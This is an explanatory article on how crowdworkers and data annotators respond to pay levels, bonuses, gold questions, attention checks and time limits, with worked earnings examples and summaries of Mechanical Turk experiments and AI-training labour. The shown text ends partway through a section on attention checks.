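# How crowdworkers and data annotators respond to changes in quality checks and pay

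## How annotation work is paid and checked

Data annotation is the work of labelling, rating, comparing or writing data so that researchers can study it or developers can train AI systems on it. People working from home through a website do much of it, and they rarely meet the people buying the labels. Buyers have to decide what to pay and how to tell careful work from careless work. Over two decades they have tried many rules, including fixed prices per item, accuracy bonuses, trick questions, hidden test items, rewards for agreeing with other workers and bans on language models. Workers respond to all of these, and may slow down or speed up, drop the task, learn to spot the test items, or paste the questions into a chatbot. Their responses affect their own income and the quality of the labels, and therefore the AI systems trained on those labels.

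### Who buys the work and what it pays

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, uses "requesters" for those who submit tasks to a platform and "workers" for those who complete them. The requester is the researcher or company that sets the task, the checks and the pay. The platform lists the work, passes on the money and, to a varying extent, polices both sides. A crowdworker does small tasks there for requesters they rarely meet. "Annotator" is a broader term that also covers expert contractors paid by the hour. The survey defines the quality of a task as the extent to which its output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. This definition is realistic, but it makes the requester the judge of whether the worker has earned the money.

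For most of this history the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed for good on September 30, 2026. Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job and later organised its workers, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. The site paid them a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

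Pay for annotation varies with workers' credentials and country. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who labels data for five platforms, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that the recruiting company Mercor puts average pay for its AI training jobs at $105 an hour. Generalists who look for errors in AI search output get $50 an hour, and one listing offers up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to figures from Yale researcher Julián Posada cited in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan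 IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

Annotators can earn less per hour than the advertised rate. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy, who took Outlier work advertised at $50 an hour. Half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour, and he earned nothing for a question that the AI model solved too quickly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client slashed the time allotted to each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, which made the hourly contract close to payment per task.

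There is often at least one other company between the AI developer and the annotator. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employed staff in a Nairobi office and logged their attendance, from platforms such as Outlier, which hire independent contractors and pay by the task. The checks described below are used mostly by platforms. Employers who can watch their staff during a shift have other ways to tell whether they are working, though supervision doesn't necessarily show whether they are thinking about the task.

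Much of the newer work consists of judging a chatbot's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies. A preference label records which of two responses a person judged better. Developers use such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps are set out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). Annotators rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people have judged the same output. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model that can score any response, and adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Labels are usually linked to scores by the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a response with score r₁ to one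 with score r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. In training the reward model, the developer finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. In the plain version of this method, a careless label counts for as much as a careful one, so bad annotation can affect the finished system.

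### The rules

Per-item pay is a fixed sum for each completed item, however long it takes. A performance-based bonus is extra pay that depends on some measure of quality.

An attention check is a question that tests only whether the worker is reading. Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, allows two kinds in its policy *Why do you need checks in your study?* Requesters may plainly instruct participants to give a particular answer, such as "Strongly disagree", or present an absurd statement, such as that the participant swims across the Atlantic to get to work. They may not hide the check in small print or make it depend on memory. Prolific has separate rules for comprehension checks, which test whether participants have understood the instructions. Participants get at least two attempts at these. If they fail, the requester may ask them to leave the study but may not reject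 them.

A gold question is a task item whose correct answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary items to measure accuracy. A worker can read every word and pass every attention check but still do badly on gold questions. On the labelling platform Appen, which calls them test questions, workers start with a quiz of only gold questions. Those who fail get no pay and can never work on that job again, according to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Gold questions also appear later in the job. If a worker's accuracy falls below the minimum, Appen removes the worker, excludes their answers from the final output and replaces those answers with someone else's, according to its *Quality Management*.

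Gold questions need known answers, which many tasks lack. Agreement rules instead compare a worker's answers with other people's. In majority voting, the requester gives one item to several people and keeps the most common answer. An agreement bonus pays a worker for giving the same answer as the others, or as a reference annotator. Peer prediction is a family of more elaborate payment rules that score a worker's answers against other people's when no correct answer is known. Daniel and colleagues cite research in which agreement worked particularly well for drawing out common knowledge, because workers knew they were being judged on similarity. They also cite a study that classed workers as cheats if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time, a rule that would penalize people with unusual but correct knowledge.

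Under a ban on language models, workers must use their own judgment instead of a chatbot's. Covert model use is doing annotation work with a language model without telling a requester who expects human judgment.

Rejection is the requester's refusal to accept a finished piece of work, and usually to pay for it. Amazon Mechanical Turk left the decision entirely to requesters, who had 30 days to approve or reject work before the site approved it automatically. Kauffman lists mass rejections among the problems that workers brought to Turkopticon, the advocacy group she organised for. Prolific gives requesters less discretion. They may reject a participant for failing at least two attention checks, or one if the study is shorter than five minutes. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* also allows rejection for clear low effort and for finishing exceptionally fast, which it defines as three standard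 deviations below the mean time. In a study that takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four minutes, that threshold is below zero, so no one can be rejected for speed. Requesters may not reject participants for missing an accuracy threshold. They can drop the data but must still pay. Participants with too many rejections are removed from the platform.

### Satisficing, fraud and honest error

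The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). He proposed that some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer when the best one would take substantial mental effort. They may search their memory incompletely, combine what they find in a biased way, or skip both steps. An annotator who satisfices does just enough work to give an acceptable answer. Prolific's *Failed attention checks*, which responds to researchers who complain of high failure rates, points out that people often look for shortcuts and skip whatever seems unnecessary to read. An attention check that looks just like the questions around it will catch some people who were answering those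 other questions well.

Fraud involves deceiving the requester about who did the work or how it was done. The worker claims a qualification they lack, runs several accounts, or passes off a chatbot's answer as their own. In an honest error, the worker reads the item, thinks about it and gets it wrong, or follows an ambiguous instruction in a way the requester did not intend. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Someone who clicks at random through a hundred items may have begun by satisficing, and people will disagree about when it became fraud. A wrong label looks the same whichever of these produced it, and a right label is not much more informative, since random guessing on a two-choice item is right half the time.

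### Hidden effort and a worked example

Requesters see workers' answers but not the effort behind them, so some try to monitor people while they work. According to Infobae, a Texas lawsuit, White v. Mercor, alleges that the company monitors its contractors' screens with a program called Insightful and deducted hours before paying them. But a screen recording won't show whether someone weighed two chatbot answers carefully or just picked the longer one.

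*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats annotation as what economists call a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) announces a contract, and the annotator (the agent) then chooses a level of commitment, θ, which the company cannot observe. In one version for preference labels, θ is the probability that the annotator judges an item properly, and otherwise they pick at random. Suppose that a fully attentive annotator would choose response A over B 90% of the time. An annotator with θ = 0.6 would choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. A fully attentive annotator looking at a closer pair might also choose A 74% of the time, so the company cannot identify the careless annotator from the labels alone. Because effort is a burden and annotators cannot prove they made it, they may make less of it than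 the company is paying for, a problem known as moral hazard.

Liu and colleagues propose a base payment plus a bonus for annotators whose answers to a set of gold questions pass a statistical test. Such a contract works only if the annotator prefers it to spending the time on something else and is best off putting in the effort the company wants. A small calculation shows how easily the second condition fails.

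In an invented example, a batch of 100 two-choice items pays $0.10 an item, or $10 in all. The requester has hidden gold questions among the 100, and a worker who misses too many loses the pay for that batch but faces no other penalty. Honest work takes 60 seconds an item and is right 90% of the time. Guessing takes 10 seconds and is right 50% of the time. Copying the answer from a language model also takes 10 seconds and is right 85% of the time. The example also assumes that errors are independent from one item to the next, and that another batch is always available, so the options can be compared by average earnings per hour.

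Doing a batch honestly takes 100 minutes, and either shortcut takes just under 17. With no check, honest work earns $6.00 an hour and a shortcut earns $36.00. With a check, the expected hourly pay is each of these amounts multiplied by the chance of passing. If a worker gets each gold question right with probability p, the chance of getting at least k out of n right is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right.

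If at least 4 of 5 must be right:

- Guessing: (5 + 1) / 32 = 18.75%
- Honest work: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.328 + 0.590 = 91.9%
- Copying: 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ = 0.392 + 0.444 = 83.5%

If at least 8 of 10 must be right:

- Guessing: (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%
- Honest work: 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 93.0%
- Copying: 45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15² + 10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 0.85¹⁰ = 0.276 + 0.347 + 0.197 = 82.0%

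| Expected earnings per hour | No check | 4 of 5 gold | 8 of 10 gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $6.00 | $5.51 | $5.58 |
| Guessing | $36.00 | $6.75 | $1.97 |
| Copying a language model | $36.00 | $30.07 | $29.53 |

Under the five-question check, guessing pays better than honest work even though a guesser fails four times out of five, because each failure wastes only 17 minutes. A ten-question check makes honest work pay better than guessing, but it does almost nothing to deter copying from a language model, because gold questions measure accuracy and the copied answers are nearly as accurate as the honest ones. Even if the requester made all 100 items gold and required 90 right answers, copying would earn slightly more than honest work, at $3.58 an hour against $3.50. Requiring 91 would make honest work pay better, at $2.71 an hour against $1.98, but the requester would then refuse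 to pay for more than half of the honest batches. If the language model were right 95% of the time, which is now the more realistic assumption for many simple items, copying would pass the ten-question check more often than honest work does.

In either version of the check, 7% or 8% of honest batches also fail by bad luck, and the worker loses the pay for 100 minutes of real work. Prolific's rule against rejecting people for low accuracy protects workers from this, so a requester there would have to put the incentive into a bonus instead. But the guaranteed pay also rewards guessing. If $5 of the $10 is guaranteed and the worker gets the other $5 for answering 8 of 10 gold questions correctly, honest work pays $5.79 an hour and guessing pays $18.98. The guaranteed part would have to shrink to about $1.07 before honest work paid better than guessing.

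Taken literally, the no-check column is too pessimistic, because it implies that nobody would work honestly for a flat price. Experiments on pay give a better idea of what people do. Some annotators care about the work. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write, told CBS News that she likes seeing the AI improve and compared it to working with a student. Most people also dislike irregular pay, as Liu and colleagues assume of their annotators, and a guesser who gets paid for one batch in eighteen has a very irregular income.

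The assumption of no further penalty leaves out reputation and the fear of losing the account. Both can be included as an amount of future earnings that the worker loses with each failed check. Under the five-question check, a penalty of 43 cents per failure is enough to make guessing worse than honest work. Under the ten-question check, a failure would have to cost about $40, or some seven hours of honest earnings, to make copying worse than honest work. Losing an account could easily cost a full-time worker more than that. But honest workers face the same penalty, and at $40 a failure their expected earnings fall from $5.58 an hour to about $3.90. The threat is also a weaker incentive where good work does not remove it. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let the company suspend payment during an investigation and close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, so an annotator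 there can be accurate for months and still lose the account.

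## What workers do when pay changes

The earnings example above assumes that workers choose whichever option pays the most per hour. If so, a requester who raises the price of an item and changes nothing else shouldn't expect better work, because the higher price rewards careful and careless answers alike. Early experiments on Mechanical Turk mostly supported this prediction. Later ones found exceptions, several of which depend on what workers expect to happen if their work is poor.

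### Base pay

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran the best-known early test, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). Workers on Mechanical Turk put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. They earned between nothing and 10 cents a set, depending on their group, and could stop whenever they liked. The better-paid workers sorted more sets, but not more accurately.

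Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one seen. When they asked workers afterwards what the task should have paid, workers at every pay level named more than they had received, and better-paid workers named higher amounts. Workers paid 10 cents felt underpaid, much as those paid 1 cent did, so they had no stronger reason to take care. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, give a simpler explanation. If every finished item earns the same, a worker earns most by making each one barely acceptable and moving on to the next. The results from the picture task fit both explanations, since both predict that better-paid workers will be no more careful. Anchoring also predicts that workers will react when their pay changes partway through a job, which Yin and colleagues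 went on to test.

In Mason and Watts's experiments, the structure of the pay mattered more than the amount. Their second experiment used word-search puzzles and paid some workers for each word they found and others only for each puzzle they completed. The second scheme, a quota, produced better work for less money. This is likely because the last word in a puzzle takes the longest to find. Workers paid per word earn no more for it than for the first, so they have less reason to keep looking, while workers on the quota earn nothing for the puzzle unless they find it. Quotas are harder to use in annotation because a requester who wants every factual error in a chatbot's answer usually doesn't know how many there are, whereas a puzzle's maker knows how many words it contains.

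Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues got a similar result for pay in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2011). They paid workers between 0 and 10 cents an image to count malaria parasites in images of blood cells. Higher pay attracted more work but did not make the counts more accurate. Accuracy improved when the researchers said the client was a nonprofit dedicated to saving lives instead of a drug manufacturer. But the evidence on such appeals is mixed. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan's tutorial *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016) describes an experiment by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner in which workers labelled medical images. Workers told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers did more labelling than those given no explanation, but were not significantly more accurate. Workers told that their labels would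 be thrown away did about as much labelling as those given no explanation, but the quality of their work was lower.

These experiments measured what people did in one sitting, but Auer, Behrend and colleagues (*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, 2021) studied whether workers would come back. They hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a half-hour survey at $0.50, $1 or $2, and promised them the same amount, twice as much or four times as much for repeating it some weeks later. Over the two surveys, the lowest-paid group earned about $1.11 an hour and the highest-paid about $10.27. In the lowest-paid group, 18% returned, compared with 70% in the highest-paid. Workers with higher starting pay also tended to think their pay was fairer.

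The raises seem to have mattered mainly because of the sums they led to. Sorting the nine groups by what the second survey paid gives a steady climb:

| Pay for the second survey | Workers who did the first | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 | 18% |
| $1 | 80 | 30% |
| $2 | 119 | 45% |
| $4 | 80 | 49% |
| $8 | 40 | 70% |

Three groups could earn $2 for the second survey. Half of the workers who had started on 50 cents came back for it, compared with 38% of those who had started on $1 and 45% of those who had started on $2. With about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

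Auer and colleagues concluded that pay had little effect on answer quality, which they measured with attention checks, runs of identical answers and comparisons of each person's two surveys. Their figures are consistent with a small effect, however. Out of five attention checks, workers who started on $2 passed an average of about a third of a check more than the others. The correlation is only 0.16, but one that large would rarely occur by chance in a sample of 359. The main analysis found no significant effect, probably because it used a model for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. The mean was 4.5 and the variance 1.2, so the model overstated the uncertainty. Workers who started on higher pay also answered the personality questions more consistently across the two surveys, although that measure covers only the 151 people who returned.

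A more serious weakness is that workers saw the pay before accepting, and the researchers posted the nine versions one after another between January and May instead of assigning people at random. Anyone put off by 50 cents for half an hour's work never entered the data, and those who accepted may have been unusually willing. Auer and colleagues also suggest that low pay did so little damage because Mechanical Turk workers feared having their work rejected and did a decent job whatever the pay.

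### Bonuses for good work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them for a base payment of $0.50. One group heard nothing about a bonus, another received an extra $1 regardless of performance, and a third could earn the $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The researchers also told half of each group that finding one mistake would guarantee the base payment.

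Without a bonus, workers with the payment guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those without it. Evidently, workers without the guarantee were working partly to avoid rejection, so a payment that seemed fixed gave them some incentive to do well. Among these workers, the performance bonus raised the number of mistakes found by 1.3. The unconditional $1 raised it by the same amount, which contradicts the earlier finding that higher pay doesn't improve quality. But because everyone received the $1, the average cost per worker was higher in that group, at $1.50 compared with $0.97 in the group with the performance bonus.

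Ho and colleagues account for these results by adding the worker's beliefs to the usual principal–agent model. A worker chooses a level of quality, q, to maximise

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about getting paid, and c(q) is what the effort costs the worker. Suppose, in an invented case, that a worker expects the requester to accept a quick read 80% of the time and a careful read 95% of the time. The careful read takes extra effort that the worker would want 20 cents to make.

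With only the $0.50 base payment, reading carefully is worth an extra 0.15 × $0.50 = 7.5 cents, so the worker reads quickly. If the requester guarantees the payment, reading carefully is worth nothing extra. If accepted work pays $1.50, reading carefully is worth 22.5 cents, and the worker does it. If the worker thinks reading carefully raises the chance of winning a $1 performance bonus from 20% to 60%, it is worth 40 cents in bonus and 7.5 cents in base pay. A 5-cent bonus would bring the total to only 9.5 cents, too little to change how the worker reads.

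This also suggests why Mason and Watts got a different answer. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier studies of base pay mostly used easy tasks or gave workers additional instructions, so workers may have had a better idea of what the requester would accept. Mason and Watts also let people sort as many sets of pictures as they liked, while Ho and colleagues allowed each worker one article. Workers with a queue of identical items, as most annotators have, lose money by spending extra time on any of them.

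The exact target made little difference. In another experiment, with 585 workers, those who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others found to earn a bonus did about as well as those who had to find 75%. Both groups did better than workers with no bonus, though the evidence is weaker for the 25% target. When the target was 100%, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because some workers gave up. The wording had a larger effect. The article contained 20 mistakes, so finding 25% of them meant finding about five, yet workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than workers whose target was "at least 5". Workers with the 25% target didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they couldn't tell when they had done enough. A requester can get more work for the same bonus by being vague about the target, but workers then have to keep going without knowing whether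 they have earned it.

The bonus had to be large enough to notice. Adding 5 cents to a base payment of 50 cents brought no improvement. Above that, an extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. One study that found no effect from bonuses had offered only 3 cents on top of 30. A very small bonus may even make performance worse. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students fifty questions from IQ tests, those offered a tiny payment per correct answer did worse than those offered none. One explanation is that a token payment weakens people's other reasons for trying.

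Bonuses improved work on some tasks but not others. When workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, a $1 bonus for getting 80% right produced better answers than a guaranteed $1.50. Bonuses made almost no difference to people transcribing handwriting, who were already 95% accurate without one. They made no difference to people transcribing heavily accented speech, even though those workers got only 75% of the words right and had plenty of room to improve.

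Ho and colleagues argue that bonuses work when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that trying harder produces better answers. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and each extra minute on the pictures with 0.17 more correct answers. Time and accuracy were not significantly related for either kind of transcription. A worker who can't make out an accent, for example, may not gain much by replaying the clip.

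This is plausible but rests on four tasks and on a comparison between workers. Those who take longer may be more conscientious, in which case a bonus wouldn't necessarily make a fast worker more accurate. Vaughan, who worked on these experiments, recalls in *Making Better Use of the Crowd* that the team was often wrong when it guessed which tasks people would do better with more effort. The advice is to run a small pilot at a flat price and see whether the slower workers do better. Extra effort probably helps with only some parts of rating chatbot answers. An annotator can check a date by spending another two minutes on it, but the extra time is unlikely to make them much better at judging which of two jokes is funnier.

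All of these bonuses need some measure of quality. Ho and colleagues checked the transcriptions against known answers and the proofreading against other workers' results. Both methods create problems, which later sections discuss.

### Raising and cutting a bonus

Most pay experiments give each worker a single rate of pay. Annotators are more likely to have a project they already work on start paying more or less than it did the week before. Yin and colleagues tested a small version of this change. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind in a row, and each task paid 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one kind of task, workers clicked whichever of two buttons was green as many times as they could in three minutes, and won the bonus for more than 400 clicks. In the other, they won the bonus for finding all five differences between two pictures. Some workers had the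 same bonus on both tasks. For others, it started at 4 cents and rose, or started higher and fell to 4 cents. The researchers explained each bonus immediately before the task it applied to.

Among workers whose bonus stayed the same, its size made no detectable difference. Workers offered 32 cents clicked no faster than those offered 4 cents, and in the picture task they found no more differences and spent no longer looking. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, so they could not tell whether even 4 cents had any effect. On the clicking task, average scores were well below 400 at every bonus level, so many workers may have thought they could not earn the bonus, whatever its size.

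Changing the bonus clearly affected performance. The table shows how performance changed from the first task to the second, relative to workers whose bonus was 4 cents both times.

| Bonus on the two tasks | Clicks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents, then 8 | +28 | +0.02 |
| 4 cents, then 16 | +47 | +0.16 |
| 4 cents, then 32 | +49 | +0.30 |
| 8 cents, then 4 | +28 | −0.10 |
| 16 cents, then 4 | −38 | −0.31 |
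| 32 cents, then 4 | −36 | −0.62 |

For the picture task, only the rise to 32 cents and the two larger cuts produced differences that chance is unlikely to explain. For the clicks, chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences except the apparent improvement after the cut from 8 cents to 4, which may well be noise. Workers whose picture bonus went up also put in more effort, spending roughly a minute and a half longer on the second task than the group that stayed on 4 cents.

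The bottom two rows matter most for a requester thinking of cutting pay. Workers in those rows had the same 4-cent bonus on the second task as the comparison group, but they did worse because their bonus on the first task had been larger. Yin and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a worker's second score from the first score, the size of the second bonus and the change in the bonus. Each one-cent increase in the bonus was associated with 1.7 more clicks, and each one-cent decrease with 1.7 fewer. Once the regression accounted for the change, the size of the second bonus had no significant effect.

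Yin and colleagues explain why the first bonus affected how workers responded to the second by combining anchoring with the fair wage–effort hypothesis from labour economics. Under this hypothesis, proposed by George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, people hold back effort when they earn less than they consider fair. New workers have little idea what clicking a button should pay, so they judge later bonuses against the first one they see. Workers who weighed only money against effort would ignore the first bonus and respond to the size of the second.

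Other evidence suggests that workers may need to do some work at the old rate before they judge new pay against it. In the identical-pictures experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers $0.50 and surprised them with a further $1 once they had accepted. These workers did about as well as others who knew from the start that they would get $1.50, but they should have done better if the advertised price alone had served as an anchor. Duncan Gilchrist and colleagues had earlier studied oDesk, a site for longer freelance jobs, and found that people hired at $3 an hour and then raised to $4 did better than people hired at $4. Those jobs lasted hours, while the Mechanical Turk task took about nine minutes.

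The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in practice, where some workers won't notice a pay change. Yin and colleagues excluded workers who could not correctly say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, which left 1,000 of the 1,214 people recruited for the clicking task and 1,000 of the 1,270 recruited for the picture task. The experiment also lasted only minutes, so it can't show how long people stay annoyed about a cut or pleased about a raise. Workers got nothing unless they finished both tasks, which discouraged them from quitting, the most obvious response to a pay cut.

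In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?* (2016), a field experiment, Daniel Chen and John Horton proposed wage cuts to people already working for them. Workers reacted by quitting, although they were more willing to stay when given a reasonable justification. The experiment found some evidence that unreasonable justifications lowered the quality of later work. When the researchers did not explicitly ask workers whether they wanted to continue, the quitting disappeared and quality did not appear to fall. A requester who cuts pay in this way may therefore see little immediate reaction, but Auer and colleagues' return rates suggest that fewer people will come back for the next job if it pays badly.

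### Paying for what can be measured

A bonus can improve work on the part of a job it rewards and worsen work on the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure some of them better than others. If effort on one part leaves less time or energy for another, paying more for the measured part means the worker gives up more money by spending effort on the unmeasured part.

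Suppose an annotator has to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice in writing. The requester can check some of the choices against known answers but has no good way to score the explanations. Suppose too that the annotator is content to spend six minutes on each item, dislikes spending more or less, and doesn't care how the time is divided between the two parts. Spending t minutes is as unpleasant as losing (t − 6)² cents. On flat pay, the annotator spends six minutes and may as well follow the instructions and give three minutes to each part.

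Now the requester adds a bonus for correct choices, which earns the annotator an average of 2 cents for each minute spent on choosing. Moving a minute from the explanation to the choice therefore earns 2 cents at no loss to the annotator. The annotator also works slightly longer, stopping at seven minutes, when the effort of another minute would outweigh the 2 cents. The annotator spends all seven minutes on the choice and none on the explanation. The requester's dashboard shows higher accuracy, but if the developer wanted the explanations to train a model to criticise its own answers, the bonus has ruined the useful part of the data.

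This case is extreme because the annotator has no preference about how to divide the time. Real annotators may take pride in their explanations, and they may have little left to check after several minutes on a choice. But the argument doesn't depend on dishonesty or laziness, since this annotator works longer than before and does what the pay scheme rewards.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the best contract when an important part of the job can't be measured, even if another part is easy to measure. An employer can also divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else for a steady wage. For annotation, that might mean paying one group per item to make choices and another by the hour to write explanations.

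Payment by results works better when workers bear the consequences of their own poor work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied an American company that switched its car windscreen installers from hourly wages to pay per installation. Output per worker rose sharply. Installers who botched a job had to redo it without further pay, so they had little to gain by rushing. Bad annotation is harder to trace to the person responsible. A developer may never connect a chatbot's odd behaviour to the people who labelled its training data, and even if it does, they may have moved on to other projects.

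The multitask problem can also arise when a payment rule uses a rough proxy for what the client wants. The Outlier contractor mentioned earlier earned nothing for a question that the AI model solved too quickly. This rule gave him a reason to make his questions difficult but not to make them worth answering, and obscure wording might have been enough to slow the model down.

### Rules about who gets paid

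Some tasks are open only to people with a particular background. This can create a very strong incentive to lie, because one answer on a screening form can decide whether a worker earns anything. *Lie for a Dime* (2017), by Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci, reports four studies on Mechanical Turk. A substantial number of workers misreported their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. Some knew whom the study wanted because it said so, while others worked it out from being turned away once or from experience with similar studies.

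When few workers qualify for a study, even a low rate of lying can make most of its participants impostors. Suppose a requester is recruiting owners of a medical device that 2% of workers own, and 5% of the other workers would falsely claim to own it. Of 1,000 workers who see the screening question, 20 would qualify honestly and 49 by lying, so 71% of the participants would be impostors. If half of all workers owned the device, the same 5% rate of lying would make fewer than one in twenty participants an impostor.

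Workers may also learn from each other which answers make them eligible for a task. Vaughan and her colleagues mapped contacts among 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers. About 13% were in touch with at least one other worker, and 90% of the connections involved online forums, where people share information about good and bad tasks. A requester can reduce false claims by asking about eligibility in an earlier, separate task that pays everyone the same and doesn't reveal which answer leads to more work.

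This is harder for AI training companies, which have to advertise for the experts they want. The pay differences are also much larger than in academic surveys. At the rates quoted earlier, a Mercor contractor with psychiatric expertise could earn up to seven times as much as a generalist. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and an AI avatar conducts the interviews, according to Bianet. Applicants trade advice on Reddit about how to pass. One who asked for help claimed strong skills in coding, mathematics and physics. This advice may help unqualified people get in, but it also helps qualified people whom an automated interviewer might wrongly reject.

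### Time limits and pay cuts in AI training work

Whether a time limit is fair depends partly on what happens when it runs out. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) describes an experiment in which people identified dog breeds from photographs that vanished after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. A limit like this is part of the task, so everyone gets the same view of the picture and nobody can fall behind by studying it for longer. It also makes the time per item more predictable, which helps requesters set a flat rate that works out to a decent hourly wage.

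The communications expert in the previous section faced a different kind of pay change, a limit on paid time. She was working for a leading AI lab through a recruiting platform when the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for late ones. Bianet, which gives her the pseudonym Victoria, has only her account, and neither the client nor the platform has given its side. One contractor's experience can't show how common such cuts are.

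The client may have capped the time because a contractor paid by the hour earns more by working slowly, and a cap limits the bill. Suppose a contractor earns $40 an hour and a careful evaluation takes 40 minutes, and the client cuts the allowance from 60 minutes to 30. If the client withholds pay only for the extra ten minutes, the contractor earns $20 for the task, which is $30 an hour. If the client withholds pay for the whole task, careful work earns nothing, and a contractor who is still checking facts at minute 29 does best to submit whatever is ready. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, contractors cut back on checking because it is harder to measure than time. Contractors who have the same instructions and care equally about the work may also fare very differently, depending on how fast they read.

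A client can reduce workers' earnings without changing the hourly rate. The number of people on Victoria's project tripled at about the time the limits changed. Tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted, and she refreshed the page, unpaid, to try to catch one. She had been billing twenty hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks. She left after a little over two months because she thought her time was better spent looking for steadier work.

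Unpaid waiting was also among the complaints that Scale AI, the owner of Outlier, agreed to settle for $12.5 million in April 2026, according to Bianet. Other claims concerned the classification of workers as contractors, invasive screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. The complaints are better evidence than a single interview that waiting time is a wider grievance, but the settlement doesn't establish how much work any contractor lost or how the waiting affected the labels.

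## How workers learn to pass attention checks

Many attention checks come from psychology, where they became routine as experiments moved online. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the articles in a leading psychology journal in 2019 used them to exclude participants. People who do surveys or small tasks for a living therefore see the same few formats repeatedly, and they can lose the payment if they fail one.

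### What the checks look like

The simplest check is a plain instruction, like the ones Prolific allows. In an example from Lundmark and colleagues, respondents are asked to choose "Slightly disagree" from seven options to help confirm that their computer is working properly. Someone clicking at random would pass one such check one time in seven, and all three of a set of three about one time in 340.

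Trick questions are harder to pass by luck. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the best-known version. It looks like an ordinary question about which sports people play, but the instructions tell them to ignore the sports and click on the title. The researchers first tried a paper version on students. Of those with no particular interest in psychology, 29% failed, compared with 14% of a similar group who were supervised.

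A factual check is a question about material the person has just read. In one of the studies that Lundmark and colleagues collected, people read about bonuses for inviting others to join a new email service. They then had to say whether they or their friend was the sender in the scenario. Because there were only two options, anyone who guessed had a 50% chance of passing.

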